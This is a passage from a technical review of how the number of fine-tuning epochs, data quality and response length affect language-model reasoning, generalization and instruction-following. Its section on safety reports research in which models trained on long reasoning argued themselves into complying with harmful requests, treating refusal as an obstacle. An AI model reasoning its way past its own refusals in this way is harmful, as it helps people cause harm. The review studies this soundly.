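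| 4 | 1,600 → 6,400 | 22.1 → 24.1 | 6.9 → 6.5 |
| 8 | 800 → 3,200 | 25.4 → 33.3 | 11.4 → 10.4 |
| 16 | 400 → 1,600 | 26.1 → 35.5 | 20.6 → 20.8 |
| 32 | 200 → 800 | 24.5 → 30.1 | 21.6 → 20.2 |

With the 8B teacher, using four times as many examples added only 1 to 3 points at one, two or four epochs, but 6 to 9 points at eight epochs or more. The extra examples therefore helped more when they were repeated more often, so a developer with plenty of compute would want both more examples and more epochs.

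With the 0.6B teacher, extra examples added almost nothing at any number of epochs, although repetition still helped a lot. Kopiczko and colleagues compare this to weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers can outperform its teacher at first but get worse with more exposure to those answers. The evidence for a decline here is weak. With the larger budget, the best share of problems solved at least once fell from 54.0 to 49.5 percent, but the best average accuracy fell by less than a point.

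A worse teacher makes more mistakes, but training on its wrong answers was evidently no worse overall than training on its correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues divided the 8B teacher's solutions by whether the final answer was correct and trained Olmo3-7B on each part. After 16 epochs on 400 examples, the model trained on wrong answers scored 29.3 percent on GPQA, 40.0 on AIME 2024 and 33.3 on AIME 2025, while the one trained on correct answers scored 23.4, 37.3 and 34.2.

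Correctness may still matter. Kopiczko and colleagues point out that the teacher probably failed on harder problems, so the two sets differ in difficulty as well as correctness. A solution of several thousand tokens may also consist mostly of sound steps even if its final answer is wrong.

The small advantage of wrong answers may be chance. After 16 epochs, the average was 31.6 percent for the model trained on correct solutions, 34.2 percent for the one trained on wrong solutions, and 26.1 percent for the one trained on 400 solutions from the same teacher that were not separated by correctness. A mixture should score somewhere between its parts, so the choice of 400 examples, or luck in training and testing, can apparently shift the average by 5 points or more. That is small compared with the gains from repetition, but large enough to make many comparisons between neighbouring cells of the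 grid unreliable.

### How much of the gain comes from learning to stop?

An attempt that reaches the token limit without an answer scores zero, however good the reasoning. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24 percent of their attempts within 30,000 tokens, although no training response exceeded 10,000. Models trained for 32 epochs finished about 89 percent.

The single-epoch models were trained on as many response endings as the multi-epoch models, because with one example per update, a run of 51,200 updates always includes 51,200 endings. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that models need to see the same responses repeatedly to learn how a long chain of reasoning concludes, but they don't test why.

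For GPQA they published the number of attempts that Olmo3-7B finished and how many of those were correct:

| Epochs | Unique examples | Finished (%) | Correct among finished (%) | Correct overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8 | 43.0 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6 | 45.7 | 28.2 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6 | 40.6 | 40.0 |

Overall accuracy is the share of attempts the model finishes multiplied by its accuracy on those attempts. From 1 to 16 epochs, the share finished tripled, while accuracy on finished attempts hardly changed. If the single-epoch model had finished 98.6 percent of its attempts with the same 43.0 percent accuracy, it would have scored 42.4 percent, slightly more than the 16-epoch model. This suggests that the whole gain comes from the model learning to end its answers.

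But the model probably finishes easy questions more often than hard ones, in which case 43.0 percent is too high an estimate for the unfinished ones. A more cautious assumption is that it would have done no better than guessing on those, with one in four correct, which would bring its overall score to 30.6 percent. Learning to stop would then account for about two-thirds of the 27-point gain, and better answers for the other third.

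The averages over all three tests suggest such a selection effect. After one epoch, Olmo3-7B answered correctly in 17 percent of attempts. If it finished about 24 percent, roughly seven in ten of its finished answers were correct, compared with just over four in ten after 32 epochs. The extra attempts that the 32-epoch model finished were presumably harder on average.

We can't make the same estimate for AIME, where guessing scores almost nothing and there is no published breakdown. The GPQA figures are somewhat uncertain, because the main results for the same three settings are 2 to 8 points lower (11.5, 20.2 and 34.0 percent) and Kopiczko and colleagues don't explain the difference. A cleaner test would make every model state an answer when it reached the token limit.

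A model is still more useful if it finishes its answers. But if repetition helps mostly by teaching the model to finish, we should expect it to help much less when the base model already finishes its answers or when the responses are short.

### Did the setup favour repetition?

Kopiczko and colleagues chose each model's learning rate by comparing single-epoch runs on 51,200 examples, then used that rate for all the model's other runs. This favors the single-epoch runs, so tuning the rate separately for each number of epochs should widen the multi-epoch runs' lead. Using the same rate throughout may also have exaggerated the decline at high epoch counts. Qwen3-4B, which declined most, had a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the other two models.

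The batch size of one is a greater concern. Each update followed the gradient of a single example, which is a noisy estimate of the gradient for the whole task. The model might need many passes because it learns little from one noisy update per example. With 32 or 256 examples in a batch, much of the noise would average out, and one pass might be enough.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with larger batches in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-32B, all with correct final answers and up to 16,384 tokens long. Three runs had 640 updates each. The first row below shows a separate, shorter run on the same 20,000 examples. Example counts are rounded.

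| Unique examples | Batch size | Epochs | Updates | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 256 | 1 | 80 | 90.5 | 44.3 | 44.6 |
| 20,000 | 32 | 1 | 640 | 92.9 | 48.0 | 46.8 |
| 2,500 | 32 | 8 | 640 | 94.9 | 61.7 | 59.9 |
| 20,000 | 256 | 8 | 640 | 95.1 | 66.0 | 63.3 |

The second and third rows match in the number of updates and examples processed. Eight passes over 2,500 examples scored 14 points higher on AIME 2024 and 13 points higher on GPQA than one pass over 20,000. Repetition also scored higher on six of the seven other benchmarks, all except HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognizes made-up information. When Ren and colleagues repeated the run in the last row with three random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points on AIME and 0.8 on GPQA, so gaps of 13 or 14 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage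 of repetition doesn't depend on a batch size of one, and it also appears in a larger model with different data.

The first two rows help separate the effect of repetition from that of the number of updates. Splitting a single pass into eight times as many updates added about 4 points on AIME and 2 on GPQA. Going through the 20,000 examples eight times with the original batch size added 22 points on AIME and 19 on GPQA. Most of the gain from longer training therefore seems to need repeated passes, or at least more processed examples, not just more updates.

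The run in the last row did best, which Ren and colleagues attribute to its more diverse data. But it processed eight times as many examples as the run above it, in batches eight times as large, so the extra compute or smoother gradients could also explain its lead of 3 to 4 points. Diversity is still a plausible explanation, because extra examples also helped Olmo3-7B after at least eight passes through them.

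The advantage of repetition was smaller here than in Olmo3-7B, whose AIME 2024 score rose from 17.7 to 44.4 percent between one and eight epochs. This may be partly because the single-epoch models in the earlier study were unusually weak. In Ren and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 12.0 percent on AIME 2024 and 39.7 percent on GPQA without any fine-tuning. In Kopiczko and colleagues' study, it scored 12.3 and 21.6 percent after one epoch on 51,200 long solutions. The prompts and token limits differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the training seems to have left the model no better at AIME and much worse at GPQA.

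Ren and colleagues found that models often get worse early in long chain-of-thought training and then recover, as a later section describes. At first, the models write long responses without making progress on the problem. The single-epoch models that finished a quarter of their attempts may still have been at this stage, but the single-pass 14B model had clearly passed it, since it scored 48.0 percent on AIME.

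### Why would repetition beat new examples?

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning brings out abilities the base model already has. On this view, a few hundred examples can be enough because they don't need to teach much mathematics, and repeating them makes the model more confident in its own way of reasoning. They present this as one interpretation and leave the explanation as an open problem.

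Ren and colleagues emphasize reasoning procedures such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,000 worked solutions to Countdown, a game in which players use basic arithmetic to reach a target number. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 14.7 to 41.7 percent. Countdown involves very little of the mathematics in AIME, so most of that gain must come from the reasoning procedures in the solutions.

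Both accounts explain why a few examples can be enough, but not why a few should work better than many. A set of 51,200 different solutions demonstrates the same procedures at least as well as 400 do.

One possible explanation is that confidence matters more in long responses. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance at each token of making an error it couldn't recover from, it would have only a 37 percent chance of avoiding such an error over 10,000 tokens. If repetition made the model more certain and cut the risk to 1 in 50,000, that chance would rise to 82 percent. Over 200 tokens, the same change would raise it only from 98.0 to 99.6 percent. Repetition did concentrate Olmo3-7B's probabilities, as this explanation requires, but neither study tests the explanation, and real models can often recover from a bad step.

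A simple test would be to sample from the single-epoch models at a lower temperature, which also concentrates the probabilities. If that closed much of the gap, this concentration would be the main benefit of repetition. If it didn't, repeated training must change which continuations the model makes more likely.

### New examples and validation loss

O'Neill and colleagues recommend the opposite, which is to add new examples and keep to about two epochs. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on three of their customer tasks (leasing, documents and security), using 10,000 or 15,000 examples for one, two or four epochs. They compared these runs with their earlier ones on 5,000 examples.

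When the total number of examples processed was the same, training on 10,000 unique examples gave a lower validation loss than training on 5,000 in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 16 percent. For example, one pass over 10,000 examples was compared with two passes over 5,000. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 unique examples lowered the loss in all 18 comparisons, by an average of 5.9 percent.

The 18 comparisons are weaker evidence than the 12 because they appear to match runs only by number of epochs, not by total examples processed. One, two or four epochs come to 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 examples processed with the smaller dataset and 15,000, 30,000 or 60,000 with the larger one, so no two totals match. The runs on 15,000 examples would then have had 50 percent more training as well as more variety. A further experiment by O'Neill and colleagues has the same problem. It tripled the data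 from 5,000 to 15,000 examples for a single epoch, which also tripled the number of updates. The loss fell by about 20 percent on the leasing task and 8 percent on the security task, with similar results for models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

Even by this measure, some repetition helped. In five of the six combinations of model and task, two epochs on 15,000 examples gave a lower loss than one epoch. Four epochs never gave the lowest loss.

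The larger problem is that validation loss was a poor guide to judged quality over several epochs in the same study, so a lower loss doesn't show that new examples produced better answers. The judged scores for these larger datasets were noisy and sometimes peaked at four epochs. We therefore don't know whether new examples or repetition leads to better answers on these tasks.

The studies may agree about loss. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, validation loss also rose with repetition, so a developer who chose the model with the lowest validation loss would probably have picked one of the weakest at answering questions.

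### What separates the results

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from differences in how they measured success. Adding new examples lowers validation loss more, while repeating the same ones leads to more correct answers on reasoning problems. An experiment that reported both measures for short and long responses would show whether the conflict has other causes.

Response length is the most likely remaining condition. The reasoning studies used solutions of up to 10,000 or 16,384 tokens. In O'Neill and colleagues' data, the average length is about 200 tokens for a leasing response, 1,000 for a security response and 3,000 for a document. A model has few opportunities to wander off or fail to stop in a short response, so the main benefit found on GPQA would mostly be missing. However, none of the three studies varied response length on the same task, and reasoning problems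 differ from customer support in many other ways.

Smaller models seem to tolerate less repetition. Qwen3-4B memorized its data faster than Qwen3-8B and peaked at half as many epochs. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, eight epochs greatly improved the 14B model but gave a 1.7B model little or no improvement. Size can't be the only factor, because Olmo3-7B is slightly smaller than Qwen3-8B but held its score through 128 epochs.

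Data quality affects the value of new examples more than the value of repetition. Olmo3-7B benefited from repeating either teacher's solutions, but adding more solutions was worthwhile only when they came from the stronger teacher. New examples can even do harm in factual question answering, as a later section describes. For a developer with a few thousand good long solutions, the evidence favours training on them perhaps eight times before paying for more. There is no comparable evidence for repeating short responses.

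## Does longer training help or hurt on other tasks?

Studies report three trajectories for out-of-distribution (OOD) performance as fine-tuning continues. In some, the score falls; in others, it rises and then falls; and in one, it drops sharply and then climbs above the base model's. The studies used different kinds of training responses and different starting models. They also use "OOD" for tests ranging from a familiar card game with one changed rule to graduate-level science after training on mathematics.

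### Decline when a rule changes

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, on two tasks and tested it on the same tasks with one rule changed. One task is a card game in which the model must combine the values of four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt says so. A king, two fives and an ace then add up to 24, but a model that still counts the king as 10 gets 21.

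The other task is navigating city streets. During training the model answers with compass directions such as "northeast", but in the OOD test it must answer with turns such as "slightly left". The table gives the share of card games solved and of navigation steps chosen correctly, both under the changed rules.

| Task | Start (%) | After further SFT (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
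| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 percent is too large to be a loss of spatial ability, because a model that picked turns at random would score higher than 1.3 percent. The model was presumably still answering with compass directions, regardless of what the prompt asked for. A later section considers whether training prompts that never vary cause this kind of failure.

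Chu and colleagues measured training by the amount of computation rather than in epochs, so we can't tell how many passes over the data led to the decline they found. Their comparison also seems to start after some SFT had already taken place, since they gave the model some SFT before reinforcement learning and both methods' figures start from the same score. If OOD performance had improved early in SFT, the improvement would have come before the first measurement.

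### A rise and then a fall

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports just such an early improvement. In its SFT runs, OOD performance rises at first and then falls while the training loss is still dropping, so the loss gives no warning of the turn. (The title refers to a recovery through reinforcement learning, which a later section covers.)

*EvoLM* (2025) found a similar peak by fine-tuning on 100,000 examples for between 1 and 32 epochs. OOD performance was best at 2 to 4 epochs and then declined, while performance on tasks like those in the training data kept improving for longer.

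That peak came after two epochs over 100,000 examples, or 200,000 examples processed. The eight-epoch runs described next processed fewer in total, about 164,000.

### A dip and then a recovery

Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base for eight epochs on 20,480 long mathematics solutions, the setup that did best in the previous section, and tracked its OOD scores throughout. The table gives average scores from three runs with different random seeds. The tests include LiveCodeBench, which covers programming, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

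| Epochs | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | IFEval (%) | Tokens per GPQA response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 61.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 40.8 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 0.5 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 71.5 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 72.8 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
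| 4 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 74.2 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

Scores on all four tests outside mathematics were lowest a quarter of the way through the first epoch, before the model had seen any example twice. Programming and MMLU-Pro scores were back above the base model's after half an epoch and GPQA scores after one, but instruction-following (IFEval) scores took between two and four epochs.

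After one epoch, scores had risen substantially in mathematics and slightly in science and programming, but had fallen in instruction-following. Ren and colleagues suggest that some earlier reports of poor generalization came from stopping training at about this point. A low learning rate makes it easier to stop too early. At 10⁻⁵ instead of their usual 5 × 10⁻⁵, scores after two epochs were 41.6 percent on IFEval and 40.1 percent on GPQA, both still below the base model's.

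Most rows of the table come from unfinished runs, because the learning rate followed an eight-epoch schedule. This matters little for the one-epoch result, since a separate run with a complete one-epoch schedule scored 42.2 percent on LiveCodeBench and 54.3 percent on IFEval, close to the table's figures.

### What goes wrong during the dip

After a quarter of an epoch, the model's responses to IFEval's short instructions averaged 28,300 tokens, up from 3,700. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so many responses must have hit it before reaching an answer, like the unfinished attempts in Kopiczko and colleagues' single-epoch models.

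The MMLU-Pro results are good evidence that the model still had its knowledge but had temporarily lost the ability to turn it into finished answers. Between a quarter and half of an epoch, accuracy rose from 40.8 to 69.5 percent and the average response shrank from 27,300 tokens to 7,400. In that interval the model trained on 5,120 mathematics solutions, which are very unlikely to have retaught it law or biology.

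Length is only part of the explanation. Over the same interval, responses to programming problems grew from 14,700 to 21,400 tokens, yet accuracy more than doubled. The reasoning itself also changed. Ren and colleagues counted phrases such as "wait" and "try again", which mark a change of approach. In wrong answers to GPQA, these appeared 26.8 times per 1,000 tokens after one epoch and 9.9 times after eight. On one geometry problem, the model after half an epoch derived an equation it couldn't solve, wrote several times that it was stuck, and continued until it ran out of tokens. After eight epochs, it made an arithmetic mistake on the same problem, then solved it a second way, found that the results didn't match, and corrected the mistake.

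Response length is therefore a rough but easily measured sign of how far training has progressed. While the average length is still near its peak, a low OOD score is probably a poor predictor of how the model will do with more training.

### How general is the recovery?

Ren and colleagues found the same dip and recovery when they trained the same model on 20,480 long programming solutions instead of mathematics data. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 37.5 to 16.2 percent and then rose to 66.9. Its IFEval score fell from 64.2 to 44.2 and ended at 73.7. Training on solutions from a different teacher, DeepSeek-R1, also produced a dip and a recovery.

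Instruction-following recovers less reliably in other model families. When Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, was trained on the mathematics solutions, its GPQA score fell from 31.6 percent to 9.6, then rose to 50.2. Its IFEval score fell from 55.2 percent to 26.5 and had recovered only to 42.3 after eight epochs. InternLM2.5-20B, a Chinese model, also ended below its starting point on IFEval, at 46.9 percent compared with 51.1.

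Some of the gains over the base model also overstate how much reasoning improved. Google's Gemma3-27B rose from 8.2 to 50.3 percent on GPQA, but the base model's score was far below chance, so it was mostly failing to give a usable answer. Part of its improvement came from learning to give one. Qwen3-14B started at 41.8 percent, so its gain is better evidence of improved reasoning.

### Poor data and weak models

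The form and source of the training responses affected the outcome at least as much as the number of epochs. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base for eight epochs on three sets of responses to the same mathematics questions. The first set was the long solutions described above. The second was the same solutions with the exploratory reasoning deleted, leaving short worked answers. The third came from NuminaMath, a public collection of human-written solutions, many of them brief and some with missing steps.

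| Training responses | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Long reasoning and answer | 66.0 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Short worked answer only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath | 14.0 | 20.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |

Training on short worked answers improved all four scores, so short responses aren't harmful in themselves. It also gave a better IFEval score than training on long reasoning did. It caused hardly any dip at the checkpoints Ren and colleagues published, which fits the idea that the dip comes from learning to write very long responses.

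Training on NuminaMath lowered every score, and longer training didn't restore them. The 8-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 29.1 percent to 9.8 percent after half an epoch and was 7.9 percent after eight. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to the quality of the solutions, but the two sets of short responses also differ in who wrote them. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the other set, belongs to the same family as the model being trained, so its wording was probably closer to what that model would have written. The human-written solutions in NuminaMath may have changed the model more, even where they were correct.

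Model capability also limited the gains. After training on the long solutions, Qwen3-1.7B-Base fell from 58.9 to 56.2 percent on MATH-500 and from 14.3 to 9.4 percent on GPQA, though it rose from 22.0 to 33.7 percent on MMLU-Pro. Its GPQA responses still averaged 28,200 tokens after eight epochs, so it had never got past the stage of long responses that the 14B model left during the first epoch. In one response it wrote dozens of times that it would check the same three numbers. Short worked answers suited it better, bringing it to 27.1 percent on GPQA, though guessing would score about the same.

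To find what the small model had failed to learn, Ren and colleagues compared how well the 1.7B and 14B models predicted eleven long training responses. The 14B model gave a higher probability to 89 percent of the tokens. Its largest advantages were often at words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", where the reasoning changes direction. The small model seems to have learned the individual calculations better than the decisions about what to try next.

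How much a model improves on other tasks doesn't depend only on its size. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but a much weaker mathematical background. Training on long solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game, raised InternLM2.5-20B's MATH-500 score only from 53.7 to 54.5 percent, while Qwen3-14B's rose from 77.8 to 91.5 percent. A model probably needs to know some mathematics already before a general habit of checking and backtracking helps much.

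### Sixteen epochs

Ren and colleagues tested whether the OOD score, which was still rising at eight epochs, would eventually fall. They extended training on the long solutions to sixteen epochs, or about 328,000 examples processed, with three learning-rate schedules.

| Peak learning rate | Schedule | Result over 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Cosine decay | Stable or still improving on most tests |
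| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Constant | Late decline on some OOD tests |
| 10⁻⁴ | Constant | Broad decline, including in mathematics |

Only the most aggressive schedule produced clear overfitting by these measures. Response length, which had fallen and settled, started to rise again as the scores dropped, so a second increase in length may be a sign that training has gone too far. Scores on several tests also dipped early and recovered with the constant learning rates, so decay doesn't explain the recovery.

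These results make the three trajectories look less contradictory. With a constant learning rate, scores on some tests dipped, recovered and then declined late in the same run. Measuring only the early part of such a run would show a fall, while starting after the dip would show a rise followed by a fall. Ren and colleagues didn't try the higher learning rate with decay, so we don't know whether decay alone would have prevented the damage. A later section discusses why step size matters so much.

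### Safety didn't recover

Training on the long solutions also made the model much more likely to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues used HEx-PHI, a set of 300 such requests, and counted an attack as successful when GPT-4.1 gave the response the worst possible score. Attacks succeeded 20.0 percent of the time on the base model, 53.7 percent after eight epochs on the long solutions, and 23.3 percent after eight epochs on the short worked answers.

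The two datasets contain the same questions and final solutions, so the exploratory reasoning must account for most of the difference. Ren and colleagues describe a pattern they call self-rationalization. The base model often refused in one sentence, while the fine-tuned model tended to begin with a warning, argue during its reasoning that the request could serve an educational purpose, and then comply. They suggest that training on long solutions teaches a model to persist until it finds a way around an obstacle, and that the model comes to treat refusal as another obstacle.

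A phrase-matching program found self-rationalization in 6.3 percent of the base model's responses, 31.0 percent after training on short answers and 67.3 percent after training on long reasoning. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because the program flags a response when its reasoning contains more than two of the listed markers, and a longer text has more chances to contain them. Across the checkpoints of the long-reasoning run, the rate of self-rationalization was almost perfectly correlated with the rate of successful attacks (0.98), but two quantities that both grow during training will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

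Unlike the reasoning scores, safety hadn't returned to its starting level by the end of training. The final attack rate was higher than the 44.8 percent average across the run's checkpoints. These are base models, so the experiment doesn't show how much safety a model with thorough safety training would lose.

### Instruction-following after customer training

O'Neill and colleagues tested conditions closer to ordinary commercial use and saw IFEval accuracy drop in about half of their configurations. In the worst case they cite, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on customer-support replies, accuracy fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. On information-extraction tasks, it was already low and stayed flat. Using LoRA did not protect against the drop.

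They conclude that most of the erosion comes from fine-tuning at all and that extra epochs deepen it. In their worst case, however, most of the loss came later. The model scored 0.78 before fine-tuning, 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. Stopping early would have preserved most of the ability here, but it would preserve much less in a configuration where the first epoch does the damage.

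With larger training sets of 10,000 or 15,000 examples, IFEval accuracy was lower after four epochs than after one in ten of twelve configurations. The average drop was 0.15. Each run was tested on only 50 prompts, so a single score has a standard error of up to 0.07, and the direction of the change is more reliable than any one figure.

Training on one customer task also lowered performance on the other three. O'Neill and colleagues scored their longest-trained models on all four tasks and compared them with the untuned models. Scores on the trained task rose by 0.32 to 0.66 for documents, support and security, but barely rose for leasing, where the untuned models already did well. Scores on the untrained tasks all fell, by 0.05 to 0.44. They report these comparisons only for the longest runs, so we can't tell whether the later epochs caused the drops.

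The learning rate also affected performance on other tasks. O'Neill and colleagues repeated one eight-epoch run on support replies with a constant learning rate. Validation loss was almost the same as with decay (0.13 and 0.14), but IFEval accuracy was 0.15 instead of 0.39. This single run suggests that large steps late in training cause some of the harm that seems to come from repetition.

### Does the data cover the methods a new task needs?

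More training examples can improve a model's performance on other tasks by showing it more ways to solve a problem. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per question, written by Qwen3-14B, matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but did worse on the other tasks.

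They then ran SFT on as many solutions as the reinforcement learning run had used. With about 39,000 correct solutions, SFT did almost as well as reinforcement learning on the other tasks. With 138,000 solutions, about 98,000 of them with wrong final answers, it matched reinforcement learning. SFT did better than reinforcement learning when most of Qwen3-14B's solutions were replaced with solutions from the model trained by reinforcement learning. In the best large mixture, 90 percent of the solutions came from that model. It had also started as Qwen2.5-7B, so its solutions were presumably close in style to what the SFT model already produced.

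Part of the poor OOD performance in the smaller runs seems to be another failure to answer properly. After SFT on about 15,600 solutions generated by Qwen3-14B, the model scored 1.1 percent on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would score roughly 10 percent. As in the dip, such a low score is a poor measure of what the model knows.

Hou and colleagues think that larger datasets helped because they contained more examples of rare solution methods. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each training solution. This produced 138 methods, a few very common and many rare. With eight solutions per question instead of one, more of the rare methods appeared over 100 times. Models trained on the larger sets also used rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and solved more questions with them. This evidence is correlational, because the larger sets contained more of everything, and it relies on one language model's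 labels.

They support the idea with a theorem about a much simpler model. Each question has K correct answers, and each answer belongs to its own solution method, which a cue in the prompt indicates. In the training data, one common method accounts for a substantial share of the answers to a question, while the share of every other method shrinks towards zero as K grows. An OOD prompt asks a familiar question but contains the cue for only one method, so only that method's answer is correct. Let p be the share of training answers to the question that use this method. For large K, the theorem gives two results:

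- if p ≥ 1/log K, the chance of a wrong answer after SFT is at most of order 1/K³;
- if p ≤ 1/K, the chance of a correct answer after SFT is at most one half.

For example, if K = 1,000, the upper threshold is about 14 percent and the lower one is 0.1 percent. A method that makes up 20 percent of the training answers transfers almost perfectly, while one that makes up 0.05 percent may fail half the time or more. The theorem doesn't cover shares between the two thresholds. Because the shares can't add up to more than 100 percent, at most six of the thousand methods can reach the upper threshold.

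The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The network has a single attention layer, and training changes only its attention weights. The output layer already links every cue to the right answer, so SFT only has to direct attention to the right cue, without adding knowledge. The vectors for the cues, questions and connecting words are at right angles to one another. Training consists of one update with a large learning rate, so the theorem doesn't cover training over several epochs.

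The theorem also doesn't fully match the experiments, because it depends on each method's share of the data, and taking more samples from the same source leaves the expected shares unchanged. A larger dataset can help by including a method that a smaller one missed, but it doesn't make a rare method common. A developer who took the theorem literally would balance the methods in the data instead of simply collecting more solutions.

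### Why the trajectories differ

The type of response in the training data explains the dip. Models trained on long reasoning first learned to write at length and only later learned to finish their answers, whereas models trained on short worked answers showed almost no dip. The studies that report a decline from the start or an early peak may have had no such phase to recover from. Chu and colleagues, for example, trained without long chains of reasoning.

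How much fine-tuning can damage a skill depends on how well the starting model has already learned it. Ren and colleagues began with base models, and their Qwen3-8B-Base scored 54.8 percent on IFEval. O'Neill and colleagues report 78 percent for what they call the untuned Qwen3-8B, even though they used a stricter version of the score, which requires a response to satisfy every instruction in the prompt. Their starting model had therefore probably already been instruction-tuned, so fine-tuning it on one customer's replies could damage a skill that a base model hadn't fully acquired.

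The learning rate can also affect the result. A rate that was too low kept Qwen3-14B in the dip for two epochs, and a high rate without decay caused the late decline.

The largest difference is probably in what the tests require. Longer training strengthens the habits shown in the training responses, and those habits may raise or lower scores on an OOD test. Checking one's work helps in science and programming as well as in mathematics. But counting a king as 10 is wrong once the rule changes, and persistence is a fault when the model should refuse.

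Two experiments come close to testing this directly. Countdown and the card game are nearly the same puzzle, since both ask for arithmetic that turns a few given numbers into a target. Training on long Countdown solutions improved Qwen3-14B at competition mathematics, while further SFT on the card game made Llama worse at that game under new rules. Neither group ran the other's test. Testing the Countdown model on a puzzle with a changed rule would show whether long reasoning makes a model more flexible or whether this model just had an easier test.

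## Which accidental patterns does the model learn?

A spurious pattern is a cue that predicts the response in the training data but has no bearing on the intended task. A model is relying on one if it still counts a king as 10 after the prompt has changed the rule. The picture on the card predicted its value throughout training only because the rule never changed.

Most cues are less reliable than that. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to decide from a customer's message whether its policy allows a refund. In 900 of the 1,000 training examples, the answer is "yes" if the message contains the word "please" and "no" if it doesn't. In the other 100, the word points to the wrong answer. Politeness has nothing to do with the policy, but a model could fit the data in any of these ways:

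| What the model does | Correct on training examples (%) | Correct on new examples of the same kind (%) | Correct where the cue is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the policy | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Follows the cue | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Follows the cue and memorizes the exceptions | 100 | 90 | 0 |

A model can reach the same training accuracy by applying the policy or by following the cue and memorizing the exceptions. Ordinary held-out examples are little better for telling these apart, because a model that follows the cue would score 90 percent, and so would one that applies the policy but gets one case in ten wrong. On test items where the cue and the policy disagree, the model that applies the policy would still score about 90 percent, while the one that follows the cue would score zero.

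A model that uses only the cue will settle at 90 percent confidence in the cue's answer. At that point, each of the 900 agreeing examples pushes the answer's score up by 0.1 and each of the 100 exceptions pushes it down by 0.9, so the totals cancel. To lower the loss further, the model has to distinguish the exceptions, either by applying the policy or by memorizing them. Extra epochs make memorizing possible, but with a steady supply of new examples the exceptions are always unfamiliar, so only applying the policy helps. If the cue were right in all 1,000 examples, neither more epochs nor more data of the same kind would correct the model.

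### How one update affects other prompts

The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on one example also changes its answers elsewhere. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break down the effect of a single update as follows:

Δ log p(x′) ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x)

The model trains on prompt x with learning rate η. Δ log p(x′) lists the resulting change in the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary at another prompt, x′. The right-hand side is easiest to read from right to left:

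- G(x) is the gradient described earlier, p − 1 for the training token and p for every other token at x. It shrinks towards zero as the model fits the example.
- K(x′, x) determines how much of that push carries over to the scores at x′. It multiplies the derivatives of the scores at x′ with respect to the weights by the same derivatives at x, so it is large when the two prompts depend on the same weights in similar ways.
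- A(x′) converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. It subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities, because raising every score equally would leave the probabilities the same.

The formula leaves out terms in η², so it is accurate only for small steps.

Suppose the only tokens are "yes" and "no". At x the model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the training answer is "yes", so G is −0.5 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no". Suppose also that η × K is 0.4 for each token's effect on itself and zero for its effect on the other. The score of "yes" at x′ rises by 0.2 and the score of "no" falls by 0.2. If the probability of "yes" at x′ was 0.30 before the update, it is now 0.39. With a K one-tenth as large, it would rise only to 0.31.

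For a response of many tokens, the change at each position is the sum of such terms over all the tokens of the training response. K then depends on both responses as well as the prompts.

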